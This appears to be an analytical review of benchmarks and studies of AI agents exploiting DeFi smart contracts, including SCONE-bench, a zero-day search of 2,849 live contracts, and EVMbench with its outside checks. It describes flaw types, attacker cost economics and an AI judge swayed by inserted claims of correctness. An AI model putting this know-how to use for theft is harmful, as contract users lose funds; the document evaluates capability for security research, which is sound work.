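The second row assumes that none of the initial $5,000 came from FPC or WebKeyDAO. The endpoints are also not quite comparable, because the final figures combine three models. Progress was still very fast on every measure, including the increase from 2% to 56% in a year, which doesn't depend on how much money the contracts held. But half of the apparent speed in dollars comes from richer contracts and larger takes per contract.

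For the models since Opus 4.5, Cheng and colleagues report a doubling time of 0.7 months. They compare this with 1.1 months for earlier models, a figure they cite from the original post, which now gives 1.3. The new test is fairer in one respect, because every model was tested on the same 12 contracts, while the original tested Opus 4.5 on a smaller set than the others. But the rates before and after Opus 4.5 come from different sets of thefts, so the drop from 1.1 to 0.7 months isn't good evidence that progress sped up.

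A single contract can also greatly change the growth rate. Suppose one model exploits ten contracts for $5 million. Three months later, a second model takes the same amount from those ten and another $15 million from an eleventh. Revenue has risen from $5 million to $20 million, a doubling time of 1.5 months, although the second model exploited only one more contract. Something like this may have happened with Truebit and Makina, which only the strongest models exploited.

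Both groups calculated their published error bands by repeatedly resampling the models and refitting the trend, so the bands measure only how much the result depends on which models they included. To measure how much it depends on FPC or Truebit, they would have to resample the contracts too. With so few contracts, and most of the money in one or two of them, the resulting range would probably be very wide.

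Xiao and colleagues expected the doubling to level off eventually, and Cheng and colleagues write that "evidently we have not yet reached this plateau". But the plateau can't be far away on these 12 contracts. Mythos Preview has already exploited all of them, so the total can rise only if a later model takes more money from the same contracts, which hold a limited amount. The size of the wider market also limits growth. Ten doublings at 0.7 months each would turn $35 million into about $36 billion in seven months, which is comparable to all the money that DeFi contracts manage.

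### Scores for newer models

Mythos Preview's $35 million appears to be the latest SCONE-bench score, although Anthropic has released stronger models since. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers four other tests of exploit writing, all on ordinary software, but not SCONE-bench. Rerunning the benchmark on this model would require new thefts, because all 12 thefts in the May test happened before its June 2026 knowledge cutoff.

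The other tests show that exploit writing has continued to improve. In one, models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Claude Opus 5. In another, models have to find a flaw in an open-source program themselves before exploiting it. All three models caused at least a crash in 79% to 80% of runs, but Mythos 5.1 reached the highest level of control on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four.

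So the most recent gains seem to come mostly from exploiting flaws rather than finding them. SCONE-bench can't separate the two skills, because an agent that misses a flaw and one that finds it but can't exploit it both score zero. The difference matters for predicting harm because an attacker who already knows of a flaw only needs an agent that can exploit it, while one who must search for targets also needs the agent to find flaws.

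### The falling cost of an exploit

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models and found that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by about two-thirds in just under six months. They give the fall as 70.2% in the text and 65.8% in a chart caption. They also report an average fall of 22% per generation, but three successive falls of 22% would compound to only 53%. The decline was probably uneven, with most of it in one or two generations. The researchers estimated the token counts by dividing the number of characters by four.

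The price per token also fell. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the model cost a third as much per token as Opus 4.1. If Opus 4, the first model in the comparison, had the same price as Opus 4.1, the cost of a successful exploit fell by about 90% in half a year. Newer models aren't always cheaper per token, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 60% more than Opus 4.5. These models may still cost less per exploit if they need fewer tokens.

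Xiao and colleagues calculate from the 70.2% figure that an attacker could get 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same budget as six months earlier. The calculation assumes that the attacker pays only for successful runs, but in a real search most of the money goes on contracts where the agent finds nothing. An agent might write exploits much more efficiently and still use just as many tokens reading a secure contract before giving up.

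The best models also find a good exploit in the first few tries more often than the best models did a year earlier, so extra attempts at the same contract now add less to their totals. This trend may help attackers more than the previous one, because they can spend less on repeated attempts and scan more contracts.

### Is $4.6 million a lower bound on harm?

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a "concrete lower bound for the economic harm these capabilities could enable". This is reasonable as a statement about capability. Three models took that much from a small set of contracts, working for an hour at a time, and the test excluded stolen keys and deception. Longer runs, better scaffolds or a wider choice of targets would probably raise the total, and later models are clearly more capable.

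The dollar total is less convincing as a lower bound on harm, because the test removes several of the worst conditions an attacker can face. The agents were given contracts known to be exploitable. When Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had to search 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, they found exploits worth only $3,694. Agents in the benchmark also faced no rivals on the fork, such as the bot that got in first at SafeMoon.

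Human thieves had already robbed all of these contracts. An agent would have added to the harm only if it had taken more than the human thief did or had robbed a contract that the human would otherwise have missed. If it had only got there first, the victims would have lost about the same amount without it. SCONE-bench counts the full value of each exploit, so we can't tell from it how much of the $4.6 million would have been additional loss.

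Xiao and colleagues describe Opus 4.5's $3.7 million as an estimate of what agents could have stolen if someone had used them to attack these contracts throughout 2025. But Opus 4.5 came out in late November, so nobody could have used it for most of the year. The figure makes more sense as a rough guide to what similar agents could steal from similar contracts later, if such contracts still exist and developers haven't used the same agents to fix them.

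The total could also be too low, because it counts what the attacker gains and victims can lose more than that. When an attacker dumps stolen tokens on the market, the price falls for everyone else who holds them. This undercount could outweigh the problems above in some thefts, but it's hard to say how often without a measure of victims' losses.

Xiao and colleagues extend the lower-bound claim to hacking in general, arguing that attacks on contracts and on ordinary software require similar skills, such as following a program's logic and checking how it handles extreme values. Results from Cheng and colleagues offer some support, since Mythos Preview led the other models on SCONE-bench and on two tests of ordinary software. But attacks that require similar skills may not be equally profitable. An attacker can profit immediately from a flaw in a contract, but can profit from a flaw in a browser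 only by selling it or using it to steal something else.

The researchers also write that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. They mean the 19 of 34 contracts in their set. The set starts in March and includes only thefts that DeFiHackLabs recorded and that fell within the test's scope. The share by value would probably be much smaller. Xiao and colleagues mention that an attacker took over $120 million from Balancer, a decentralized exchange, in November 2025. That is 26 times the agents' total for the later thefts, so either the set leaves Balancer out or no agent took much from it.

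## A search of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws

SCONE-bench can show revenue but not profit, because it leaves out the cost of examining sound contracts. That cost could easily exceed the revenue from flawed ones. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues tried to measure it by running two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The GPT-5 agent made a profit of $218, counting only the cost of the model.

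The search also avoids most of the contamination problem, because a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody has reported.

### From 9.4 million contracts to 2,849

The researchers started with all the contracts launched on Binance Smart Chain over six months and applied four filters.

| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Launched between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows ERC-20, the standard interface for tokens | 73,542 |
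| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has published source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 in liquidity on decentralized exchanges | 2,849 |

Searching all 9.4 million contracts without filters would have been impractical. At an average of $1.22 per contract, GPT-5 would have cost about $11.5 million to run.

The filters also limit what we can conclude from the result. They exclude contracts that hold other people's tokens but aren't tokens themselves, as well as about 40% of the traded tokens, which lacked source code, though a thief could attack some of those from the bytecode. The $1,000 minimum is also low. A thief who emptied the pools of a token at that threshold would get about $1,000 at most, less than GPT-5's search cost per flaw found.

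### Two flaws and a profit of $218

Each agent had one attempt at each contract. Both found the same two zero-days and wrote exploits that took $3,694 on a fork. The first flaw was in a token whose function for estimating a holder's rewards also credited the caller with extra tokens. The second was in a service for launching tokens, where anyone could collect the trading fees on a token if its creator had not named a recipient. The first exploit was worth about $2,500, which leaves about $1,200 for the second.

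| GPT-5 | Whole search | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

GPT-5 had to examine about 1,425 contracts for each flaw it found, which is how a $1.22 scan turns into a cost of $1,738.

Xiao and colleagues report these figures only for GPT-5, which they chose because it was cheaper to run. The search breaks even at an average cost of about $1.30 per contract. If Sonnet 4.5 cost more than that, its search lost money even though it found the same flaws.

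Other small changes would also have turned the profit into a loss, or made it much larger:

| Change | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,694 | $3,476 | $218 profit |
| GPT-5 misses the smaller flaw | about $2,500 | $3,476 | about $980 loss |
| GPT-5 misses the larger flaw | about $1,200 | $3,476 | about $2,280 loss |
| Rivals take half the money first | $1,847 | $3,476 | $1,629 loss |
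| A filter halves the list and keeps both flaws | $3,694 | $1,738 | $1,956 profit |
| The thief exploits the larger flaw at its June peak | about $20,000 | $3,476 | about $17,000 profit |

The last row reflects an estimate by Xiao and colleagues that the first flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's pools held the most money. Most of that money was gone by October, so timing mattered far more than the price of the model. A thief who scanned contracts continually might do much better than one who scanned them all on one day.

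Whether a search makes money also depends on luck. Suppose searches of this size find two flaws on average, each worth $1,847. If the finds are independent, about 40% of searches would find one flaw or none and lose money. The true average is also very uncertain, because finding two flaws in one search is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

### Costs outside the accounts

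The $218 profit subtracts only the cost of the model. Somebody also had to build the agent, choose the filters and supervise the runs, and a few hours of a programmer's pay would use up the whole profit. A real thief would also pay transaction fees, though these are usually small on Binance Smart Chain, and would have to launder the money and risk being caught.

The largest omission is probably competition. Gervais and Zhou's calculation for A1 assumes that the thief has only a 50% chance of reaching a flaw first, and applying that assumption here gives the $1,629 loss in the table.

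Checking whether a reported flaw is real may be less work for thieves than for defenders. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, has used agents to look for flaws in the blockchain's own network software and warns of "drowning in confident-sounding noise". The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* reports that the foundation's researchers accept a finding only once they can reproduce the failure independently. They say the bottleneck has "moved from finding bugs to trusting the results". A thief who targets contracts can do most of this checking by running the exploit on the fork and seeing whether it makes money. Defenders also need to know about flaws that nobody can profit from, and they have to report what they find.

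### How the search could become cheaper

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. They spent most of their money on contracts where the agent found nothing, so they describe their costs as a rough upper bound. They suggest that attackers could use patterns in the bytecode or a developer's previous launches to skip unpromising contracts. Other researchers are already building filters for defensive use. *DeFiScreener* (2026), for example, describes a tool that compares a contract's source code with past attacks before anyone pays for a closer look. Margins are so thin that halving the list of contracts without losing either flaw would multiply the profit by nine.

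Better models would also help by finding flaws that GPT-5 missed. Cheng and colleagues found that models had improved greatly on past thefts by May 2026. But those contracts were also known to be vulnerable, so the results don't show how much more a search like this one would earn.

A thief would have less room to increase profits just by spending more, because the agents had already examined every contract that passed the filters, covering six months of launches on one of the busiest blockchains. To repeat the $218 profit, a thief would need to move to other blockchains, older contracts or the contracts that the filters removed, where the yield could be higher or lower. Running the agent on the same list again would cost another $3,476 and be profitable only if it found new flaws worth more than that.

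The agents may well have missed some flaws. Xiao and colleagues write that $1.22 pays for an agent to "exhaustively scan" a contract, and Gizmodo repeated the claim, but one attempt is not exhaustive. The researchers also say that some of the contracts may have had flaws beyond the agents' abilities. Later evidence suggests that agents can miss a lot. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, gave three agents 387 contracts with known flaws, using a test environment derived from SCONE-bench. The agents correctly identified the cause in only 23.5% of cases. At that rate, two finds would imply eight or nine flaws among the 2,849 contracts.

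This is only a rough guess, because the models differed and naming a flaw's cause is a different task from making money from it. The overlap between the flaws that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found is also evidence against it, since the two agents would probably have found different flaws if there had been many others of similar difficulty. They may have found nearly all the easy flaws and missed all the hard ones.

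### Two owners nobody could reach

Xiao and colleagues ran their exploits only in simulation, so the search left the money in the live contracts. They wrote to the developers of the first contract, using contact information in the source code, and got no reply. They then began arranging a rescue with SEAL, the Security Alliance, a non-profit that responds to cryptocurrency emergencies. Before they finished, an anonymous white-hat (a hacker who exploits a flaw to protect the owners) independently recovered all the money at risk and returned it to the owners.

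The researchers could find no contact information for the second contract. Four days after the agents discovered its flaw, a thief independently exploited it and took about $1,000 in fees. The agents had taken about $1,200 on the fork, so the simulation seems to have been fairly accurate in this case.

People who find a software flaw usually tell those responsible and give them time to fix it before making it public. Huang, Ji and colleagues give the example of the Linux kernel, which has identifiable maintainers and an established process for releasing fixes. A smart contract, however, may have a pseudonymous owner, no channel for reports and code that nobody can change.

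Even a prompt reply might not have been enough. Unless a developer has built in a way to upgrade or pause a contract, the main option is to ask users to withdraw their money, but a public warning could also lead thieves to the flaw. Publishing the flaw has the same drawback. If the researcher keeps quiet, the next person who finds the flaw can take the money, which is what happened with the fees. A researcher can also take the money for safekeeping, but would have to run the exploit on the live blockchain without the owner's permission and then work out whom to repay.

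A thief has none of these problems, so an agent that finds flaws equally well for both sides may still help thieves more when the contract is already live and its owner is anonymous. Before launch, the developer has the advantage, because they know whom to tell and can still change the code. Both agents found both flaws on a single attempt, so a scan costing about $1.22 would probably have caught either flaw before launch.

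Projects that do accept reports may also become harder to reach. zkSecurity, a security firm that sells an AI auditing tool, writes in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that AI-generated reports are flooding bug bounty programmes, and that closing a programme because of the noise is "becoming a norm". Huang, Ji and colleagues note that Code4rena, a platform for security audits, discourages AI-generated submissions because so many are invalid. These policies save reviewers time but make it more likely that a real warning goes unread.

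### Is profitable autonomous theft feasible?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that "profitable autonomous exploitation can happen today". The evidence for autonomous exploitation is good. People chose the filters and built the scaffold, but the agents found the flaws and wrote the exploits themselves. Two different models found the same two flaws among thousands of contracts, which would be very unlikely if they had been guessing. A real thief then used one of the flaws, so it also existed outside the fork.

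The evidence for profit is much weaker, consisting of two finds and a 6% margin that leaves out several costs. Both flaws were fairly simple, and they yielded less than a hundredth of the $240,000 average for the agents' successes on the 2025 thefts. GPT-5 roughly covered its own running costs in October 2025. Even so, a cheaper model or a better filter could have made the search clearly profitable without any new ability to find flaws.

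Competition makes it harder to forecast from these accounts. Somebody else independently found each of the two flaws around the same time, with or without AI. As searching gets cheaper, more people will presumably do it, and each will find fewer flaws that nobody else has reached. Profits per thief could therefore stay low even as total theft rises, and victims lose the same amount however many thieves were searching.

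For the same reason, a small profit doesn't mean the harm is negligible. zkSecurity argues that cheap attempts make small projects newly worth attacking, even if most of the AI's attempts fail. It cites the security firm PeckShield's monthly hack counts, which rose from 16 in January 2026 to 50 in August. But the August hacks cost victims $136 million, an average of about $2.7 million each, more than a thousand times the average find in this search. The counts are therefore weak evidence about thefts of $1,000 or $2,000, many of which may never be included.

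### A later search of bug bounty projects

*EvoPoC* (2026) reports a smaller search, covering projects in an open bug bounty programme run by Secure3, an auditing platform. The paper's agent, also called EvoPoC, draws on a structured library of past flaws and checks whether an attack is feasible and profitable before running it. It found 21 previously unknown flaws in five projects, and the developers confirmed or fixed 16 of them. The bounties came to $2,900, or about $181 for each of those 16.

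The bounty per flaw is about a tenth of the $1,847 that GPT-5 took per exploit in simulation, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the flaws EvoPoC found would have blocked users or miscalculated their rewards without letting a thief take anything. Only two of the 16 were high severity. The paper gives no dollar cost for the search, so we can't tell whether the $2,900 in bounties covered it.

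*EvoPoC* describes the result as securing about $70.6 million. That figure is the total value held by four of the projects, not an estimate of what a thief could have taken. Both high-severity flaws were in a project that held $128,000. Another $32 million of the total was held by a project whose developers had acknowledged three flaws but not yet fixed them when the paper appeared, so it was premature to call that money secured.

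Developers responded far better than in the 2025 search, where Xiao and colleagues heard from neither owner. These projects had invited reports and offered to pay for them, so a better response was to be expected. Their developers had fixed ten of the 16 flaws they accepted, including both serious ones.

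## EVMbench: finding, fixing and exploiting flaws, and two outside checks

The tests of A1 and SCONE-bench score only theft, while EVMbench gives separate scores for finding, fixing and exploiting flaws. OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released it in February 2026. In their first results, agents were much better at stealing money than at finding or fixing flaws. Two outside research groups then checked the benchmark. One found errors in its list of flaws, and the other found that agents with good scores could not carry out any of 22 recent thefts.

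### Three tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits. Most come from contests on Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code within a fixed period. Several come from the audits of Tempo, a blockchain built for payments.

In Detect, the agent reads a project's code and writes a report. An AI judge compares the report with the flaws human auditors found, and the score is the share of those that the agent also found. In Patch, the agent edits the code so that a known attack fails and the project's original tests still pass. In Exploit, the agent must drain money from contracts running on a local blockchain. Software replays its transactions and checks the balances.

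The sets of flaws differ in size, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a post from a security vendor. These were the best scores at launch:

| Task | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

In Exploit, an agent that drains only some of the money gets partial credit based on the fraction it took. A contract that holds a lot of money therefore counts no more than one that holds little, which avoids the main problem with SCONE-bench's dollar total.

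EVMbench also scores Detect in dollars, by adding up the rewards that auditors originally earned for the flaws the agent found. This score varies much more between runs than a count of flaws does. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, ran GPT-5.5 on Detect three times under identical conditions. The model found 79, 79 and 78 flaws, but its share of the reward money was 50%, 64% and 56%.

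The local blockchain is fresh, not a fork, so it contains only what the test needs, sometimes including simplified stand-ins for real contracts. Attacks that depend on precise timing or on more than one blockchain are out of scope. OpenAI warns that many widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than those in the benchmark and may be harder to exploit.

### Why 72.2% became 71.0%

OpenAI's page now lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 71.0% on Exploit, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Early reports, such as The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*, gave 72.2% and 31.9%. They also gave a total of 120 flaws, while the page now lists 117.

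OpenAI doesn't explain the changes, but judging from the percentages, it seems to have removed one of the 24 Exploit flaws. If each model had three runs, this would have cut the number of results from 72 to 69. GPT-5.3-Codex's score would have gone from 52 out of 72 (72.2%) to 49 out of 69 (71.0%), and GPT-5's from 23 out of 72 (31.9%) to 23 out of 69 (33.3%). That would mean GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited the removed flaw in all three runs and GPT-5 in none, so one score fell and the other rose.

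The correction hardly affects the comparison between the two models. Progress was fast on either version. Yukseloglu (2026) reports in Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench*, that the top models exploited less than 20% of such flaws when the project began. But the test is small, so a single flaw changes a score by about four percentage points.

### Are agents better at theft, or is theft easier to score?

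OpenAI suggests that agents do best on Exploit because the objective is explicit, so they keep trying until they have drained the funds. In Detect, they sometimes report one flaw and stop without checking the rest of the code. In Patch, they have trouble removing a subtle flaw without breaking something else.

This is plausible. An agent trying to steal money can see from its balance that it has failed, while an agent writing a report can't tell how many flaws it has missed. A1 also benefited greatly from running its exploits and seeing the results.

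The scores don't show how large this effect is, though, because the three tasks use different sets of flaws. When Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29% of the Detect flaws but scored 61% on Exploit, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 17% and 46%. An agent usually has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, so either the Exploit flaws must be easier to find than the average Detect flaw, or experimenting on a live blockchain must help agents find them. Detect scores for the same 24 flaws used in Exploit would help to separate the two explanations.

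Detect is graded more harshly than Exploit in one respect. It gives credit only for flaws that the human auditors listed, because OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's other findings are real. Exploit checks where the money went, so it presumably rewards any route that works. But Detect has no penalty for false alarms, so an agent can raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. In the first of its three runs for Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reported 274 findings, of which 79 matched a listed flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 308, of which 62 matched.

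The AI judge seems to be a smaller source of error. Peng and colleagues tested it on altered reports. It accepted all 120 that still described the right flaw and three of 120 that did not. It accepted four of the incorrect reports when the researchers added text claiming that the findings were correct.

An incomplete search is also a much bigger problem for a defender than for a thief. In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%), but it found at least one in 30 of the 40 projects, though some of those flaws may not have been worth exploiting. Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, made the same point in a May 2026 post that Gao and colleagues quote: "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit".

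### OpenZeppelin's review

OpenZeppelin (2026) published the first outside check on 2 March, less than two weeks after the benchmark's release. Its researchers were concerned about contamination, because most of the audits were public before the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but that doesn't help if a model was trained on the audit report. The researchers therefore looked at the audits dated after August 2025, which were the least likely to be in the training data.

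In this subset they found four flaws that EVMbench lists as high severity but that nobody could exploit in practice.

| Claimed flaw | Why it fails, according to OpenZeppelin |
|---|---|
| An attacker can make repeated withdrawals before the contract updates its records. | The contract still subtracts every withdrawal, and the whole transaction fails if they add up to more than the attacker owns. |
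| Someone can reuse a signed payment voucher on another network. | The signature covers the network's identity, so it isn't valid on any other. |
| A subtraction that goes below zero lets an attacker drain a deposit. | The contract's programming language automatically cancels a transaction when this happens. |
| A trader can cancel the same order twice and get two refunds. | The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract rejects a second one. |

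These claims are about whether an attack works, so they are less subjective than claims about how serious a flaw is. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was developing its own AI tools, which gives it a reason to criticise a rival standard, but anyone can check its arguments against the code.

Yukseloglu writes that each task comes with an "answer key" to verify that it is solvable, which is hard to reconcile with four attacks that don't work. The errors may affect only Detect. OpenAI says it made sure that the flaws in Patch were exploitable and wrote custom graders for Exploit, but Detect only compares one written description with another. An agent would therefore lose points in Detect for correctly ignoring the four false flaws and gain points for reporting them.

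OpenZeppelin says four errors are enough to "reorder a leaderboard". That is true of the middle of the table, where ten of the 26 configurations Peng and colleagues tested were within four flaws of each other. Removing the four errors would change the top score, Claude Opus 4.6's 47.5%, only slightly, to between 45.7% and 49.1%, depending on how many of them the model had reported.

The review covered only part of the benchmark, so there could be more errors. All four it found are in the Tempo tasks. OpenZeppelin attributes them to the inconsistent quality of public data about security issues, but Yukseloglu describes some of the benchmark's tasks as custom ones based on unreleased contracts, which seems to fit Tempo better. The four errors are therefore little evidence about the Code4rena flaws that make up most of the set.

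It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected them. The total has since fallen by three, but OpenAI's page doesn't mention the review or list the removed flaws. If one of the three was the Exploit flaw that GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited in every run, that flaw was probably not one of OpenZeppelin's four, so at least two of the four would still be in the benchmark.

### A rerun with 26 configurations

Peng and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, carried out the second check in late February and early March. They first reran EVMbench's own tasks with more combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort (a setting for how long a model can think before it responds), testing 26 on Detect and 15 on Exploit. They left out Patch because they thought it mostly measured whether an agent could find the flaw.

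The best Detect score, 47.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, was close to the original best of 45.6%, but the Exploit results were quite different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on its reasoning effort. OpenAI had reported more than 70% for the same model in the same scaffold.

Peng and colleagues don't explain this gap of at least 20 points. They ran most configurations only once, and some runs hit a time limit. They also reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and say they can't rule out that it supplied something different from the official versions. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a reason not to read much into small differences between models on this test. The same caution applies to GPT-5.2's scores on Exploit, which were 37.5% at low effort, 16.7% at medium, 23.6% at high and 29.2% at the highest setting.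 The paper suggests the model may overthink simple attacks, but with 24 flaws and one run per setting, chance could easily produce this pattern.

None of the 26 configurations found either flaw in a project called Sequence, where the errors involved how the contract checks nested signatures. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the relevant part of the code as secure. Only one configuration found a flaw in Coinbase's wallet that let someone replay an instruction on a different blockchain, but all 26 found the flaw in a project called Canto. The easy cases tended to involve familiar errors, such as a missing check on who is calling a function.

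### How much the scaffold matters

Peng and colleagues ran three models both in their makers' own scaffolds and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The table shows how many of the 120 Detect flaws each combination found.

| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 | +3 |
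| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 29 | +3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 33 | +6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, highest | 30 | 28 | −2 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, but this is weak evidence that it is the better scaffold. If the two were equally good, one or the other would still win at least five of six about 22% of the time. Changing only the reasoning effort of GPT-5.3-Codex within OpenAI's scaffold also moved its score by up to seven flaws, in no consistent direction.

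Gao and colleagues later ran a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three scaffolds. The model found 32 flaws using Anthropic's scaffold and 34 with each of the other two, OpenAI's and OpenCode. So the choice between general-purpose coding scaffolds probably matters little on this task.

Specialised guidance can matter much more. Gao and colleagues collected 83 "skills" for auditing contracts, which are folders of instructions and reference material that an agent can open when needed. With these available, GPT-5.5 found 97 flaws (80.8%), up from 79 (65.8%), and two repeat runs showed similar gains. It opened at least one skill in each of the 40 audits. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any, and its score barely changed (62 to 64). The three DeepSeek configurations hardly opened any either, and each did slightly worse. An agent may therefore score much higher with better instructions, provided that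 the model is good enough to use them.

### Twenty-two thefts after the models' release

Peng and colleagues then turned to the 22 thefts they had collected from after mid-February 2026, which were too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Each involved one serious flaw, a confirmed loss on a live blockchain, and an attack that could be reproduced in isolation.

In the detection test, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of 20 cases (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort found it in 13 of 22 (59%). The percentages differ only because the researchers could not grade two of the cases for Opus. The weakest of the eight configurations, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found six of 20. Six of the flaws were each found by at least seven configurations, and four were found by none.

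Seven of the eight configurations scored higher here than on EVMbench, where contamination was possible. GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort had found only 22.5% of the flaws on EVMbench. The Gemini configuration fell from 37.5% to 30%. The comparison isn't direct, because each theft has one flaw to find and at least some of the new flaws were simple. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that the agents relied mainly on memory, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

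None of the 110 exploitation attempts succeeded. Five agents each tried all 22 thefts, with six hours for each, on a fork taken one block before the real attack. They needed only to finish with a net profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up the blockchain's state without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions. Others didn't understand how the target depended on other contracts, or couldn't put together the long series of steps an attack required.

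The five agents faced the same 22 thefts and may well have failed for the same reasons, so it is safer to treat zero successes in 110 attempts as zero in 22. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in eight. If all 110 attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be below 3%.

The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) reports that BlockSec's co-founder Yajin Zhou, one of the paper's three authors, concluded that "replacing humans is not close" in auditing. The detection results support him, since even the best agent missed a third of the flaws. The Block goes too far in its own reading that state-of-the-art AI is "far from running real-world exploits". In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are older than any of the five agents' models, had already found two unreported flaws in live contracts and exploited them on a fork.

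### Why zero here and 65% elsewhere

This result seems to conflict with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were robbed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Both tests used real thefts and forks of real blockchains, but the agents worked under different conditions.

| | SCONE-bench | The 22 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Attempts | Best of up to 8 | 1 |
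| Starting money | A million native tokens | The agent had to prepare the tokens for the attack |
| Tools | Command line, file editor, tool for finding the best token swap | Blockchain queries and standard contract-testing software |
| Success | Gain of at least 0.1 native tokens | Any net profit |

Several of these differences can't explain the gap. The agents that failed had more time and an easier threshold. They had no hints, but agents also have to find the flaw themselves in SCONE-bench and in the standard version of EVMbench's Exploit task. The age of the models can't explain the gap either, because the five agents included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both newer than Opus 4.5.

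The number of attempts explains only part of the difference in results. To succeed on 65% of contracts within eight independent attempts, an agent needs an average success rate of at least 12% per attempt. At that rate, 110 single attempts would produce about 13 successes.

The starting money and the swap tool may matter more. Human thieves can often borrow what they need, but Peng and colleagues list borrowing among the steps their agents failed to combine. Giving an agent the money and a tool for selling what it steals removes some of its hardest steps. EVMbench's fresh blockchain also simplifies the task, because the agent has far fewer surrounding contracts to understand.

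The 22 thefts may also have been harder to reproduce on average, though this can't be the whole explanation if agents failed even on the six flaws that almost all of them could spot. Running the same agent on the same thefts under both sets of conditions would be the simplest test. Until someone does that, the zero is good evidence that early-2026 agents struggled with this setup, but weaker evidence that they couldn't rob live contracts.

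It is also weak evidence about later models. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the contracts behind all 12 of the 2026 thefts in SCONE-bench's rerun, though that benchmark provides more generous tools and allows up to eight attempts.

### Is finding a flaw harder than exploiting it?

EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck", based mainly on an experiment that gave GPT-5.2 hints. The hints raised its success rate from 63% to 96% on Exploit and from 39% to 94% on Patch, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

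But there was more than one kind of hint, and Peng and colleagues give some of the results separately:

| What GPT-5.2 was told | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 39% |
| Which mechanism is broken | 76.4% | 90.2% |
| That, plus further hints related to the grading | 95.8% | 94% |

For repairs, this supports the EVMbench paper's conclusion. Once GPT-5.2 was told what was broken, it could nearly always fix it. For exploits, being told what was broken accounts for only about 14 of the 33 points gained. The rest came with the more specific hints, so the model often couldn't exploit a flaw even after being told about it.

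Peng and colleagues say that their 22 thefts "directly contradict" the claim about discovery. The best support for this is that no agent exploited the six flaws that nearly all configurations detected, so finding those flaws was clearly not the main difficulty. The model rankings also suggest that detecting and exploiting flaws are separate skills. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead on Detect but came second to Sonnet 4.6 on Exploit, while Gemini 3 Pro came last on Detect and tied for fourth on Exploit. The rankings should have been more alike if finding flaws were the only real obstacle, although single runs make them unreliable.

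Both sides are probably right about their own tests. On a fresh blockchain with a few contracts, understanding the flaw is much of the task. On a fork of a live blockchain, the agent also has to obtain the right tokens, deal with other contracts and sell what it takes. Repair may also be harder on deployed contracts than EVMbench suggests. Huang and colleagues report that the best configuration repaired only 23.4% of the flaws behind past thefts, compared with 43.7% for exploitation.

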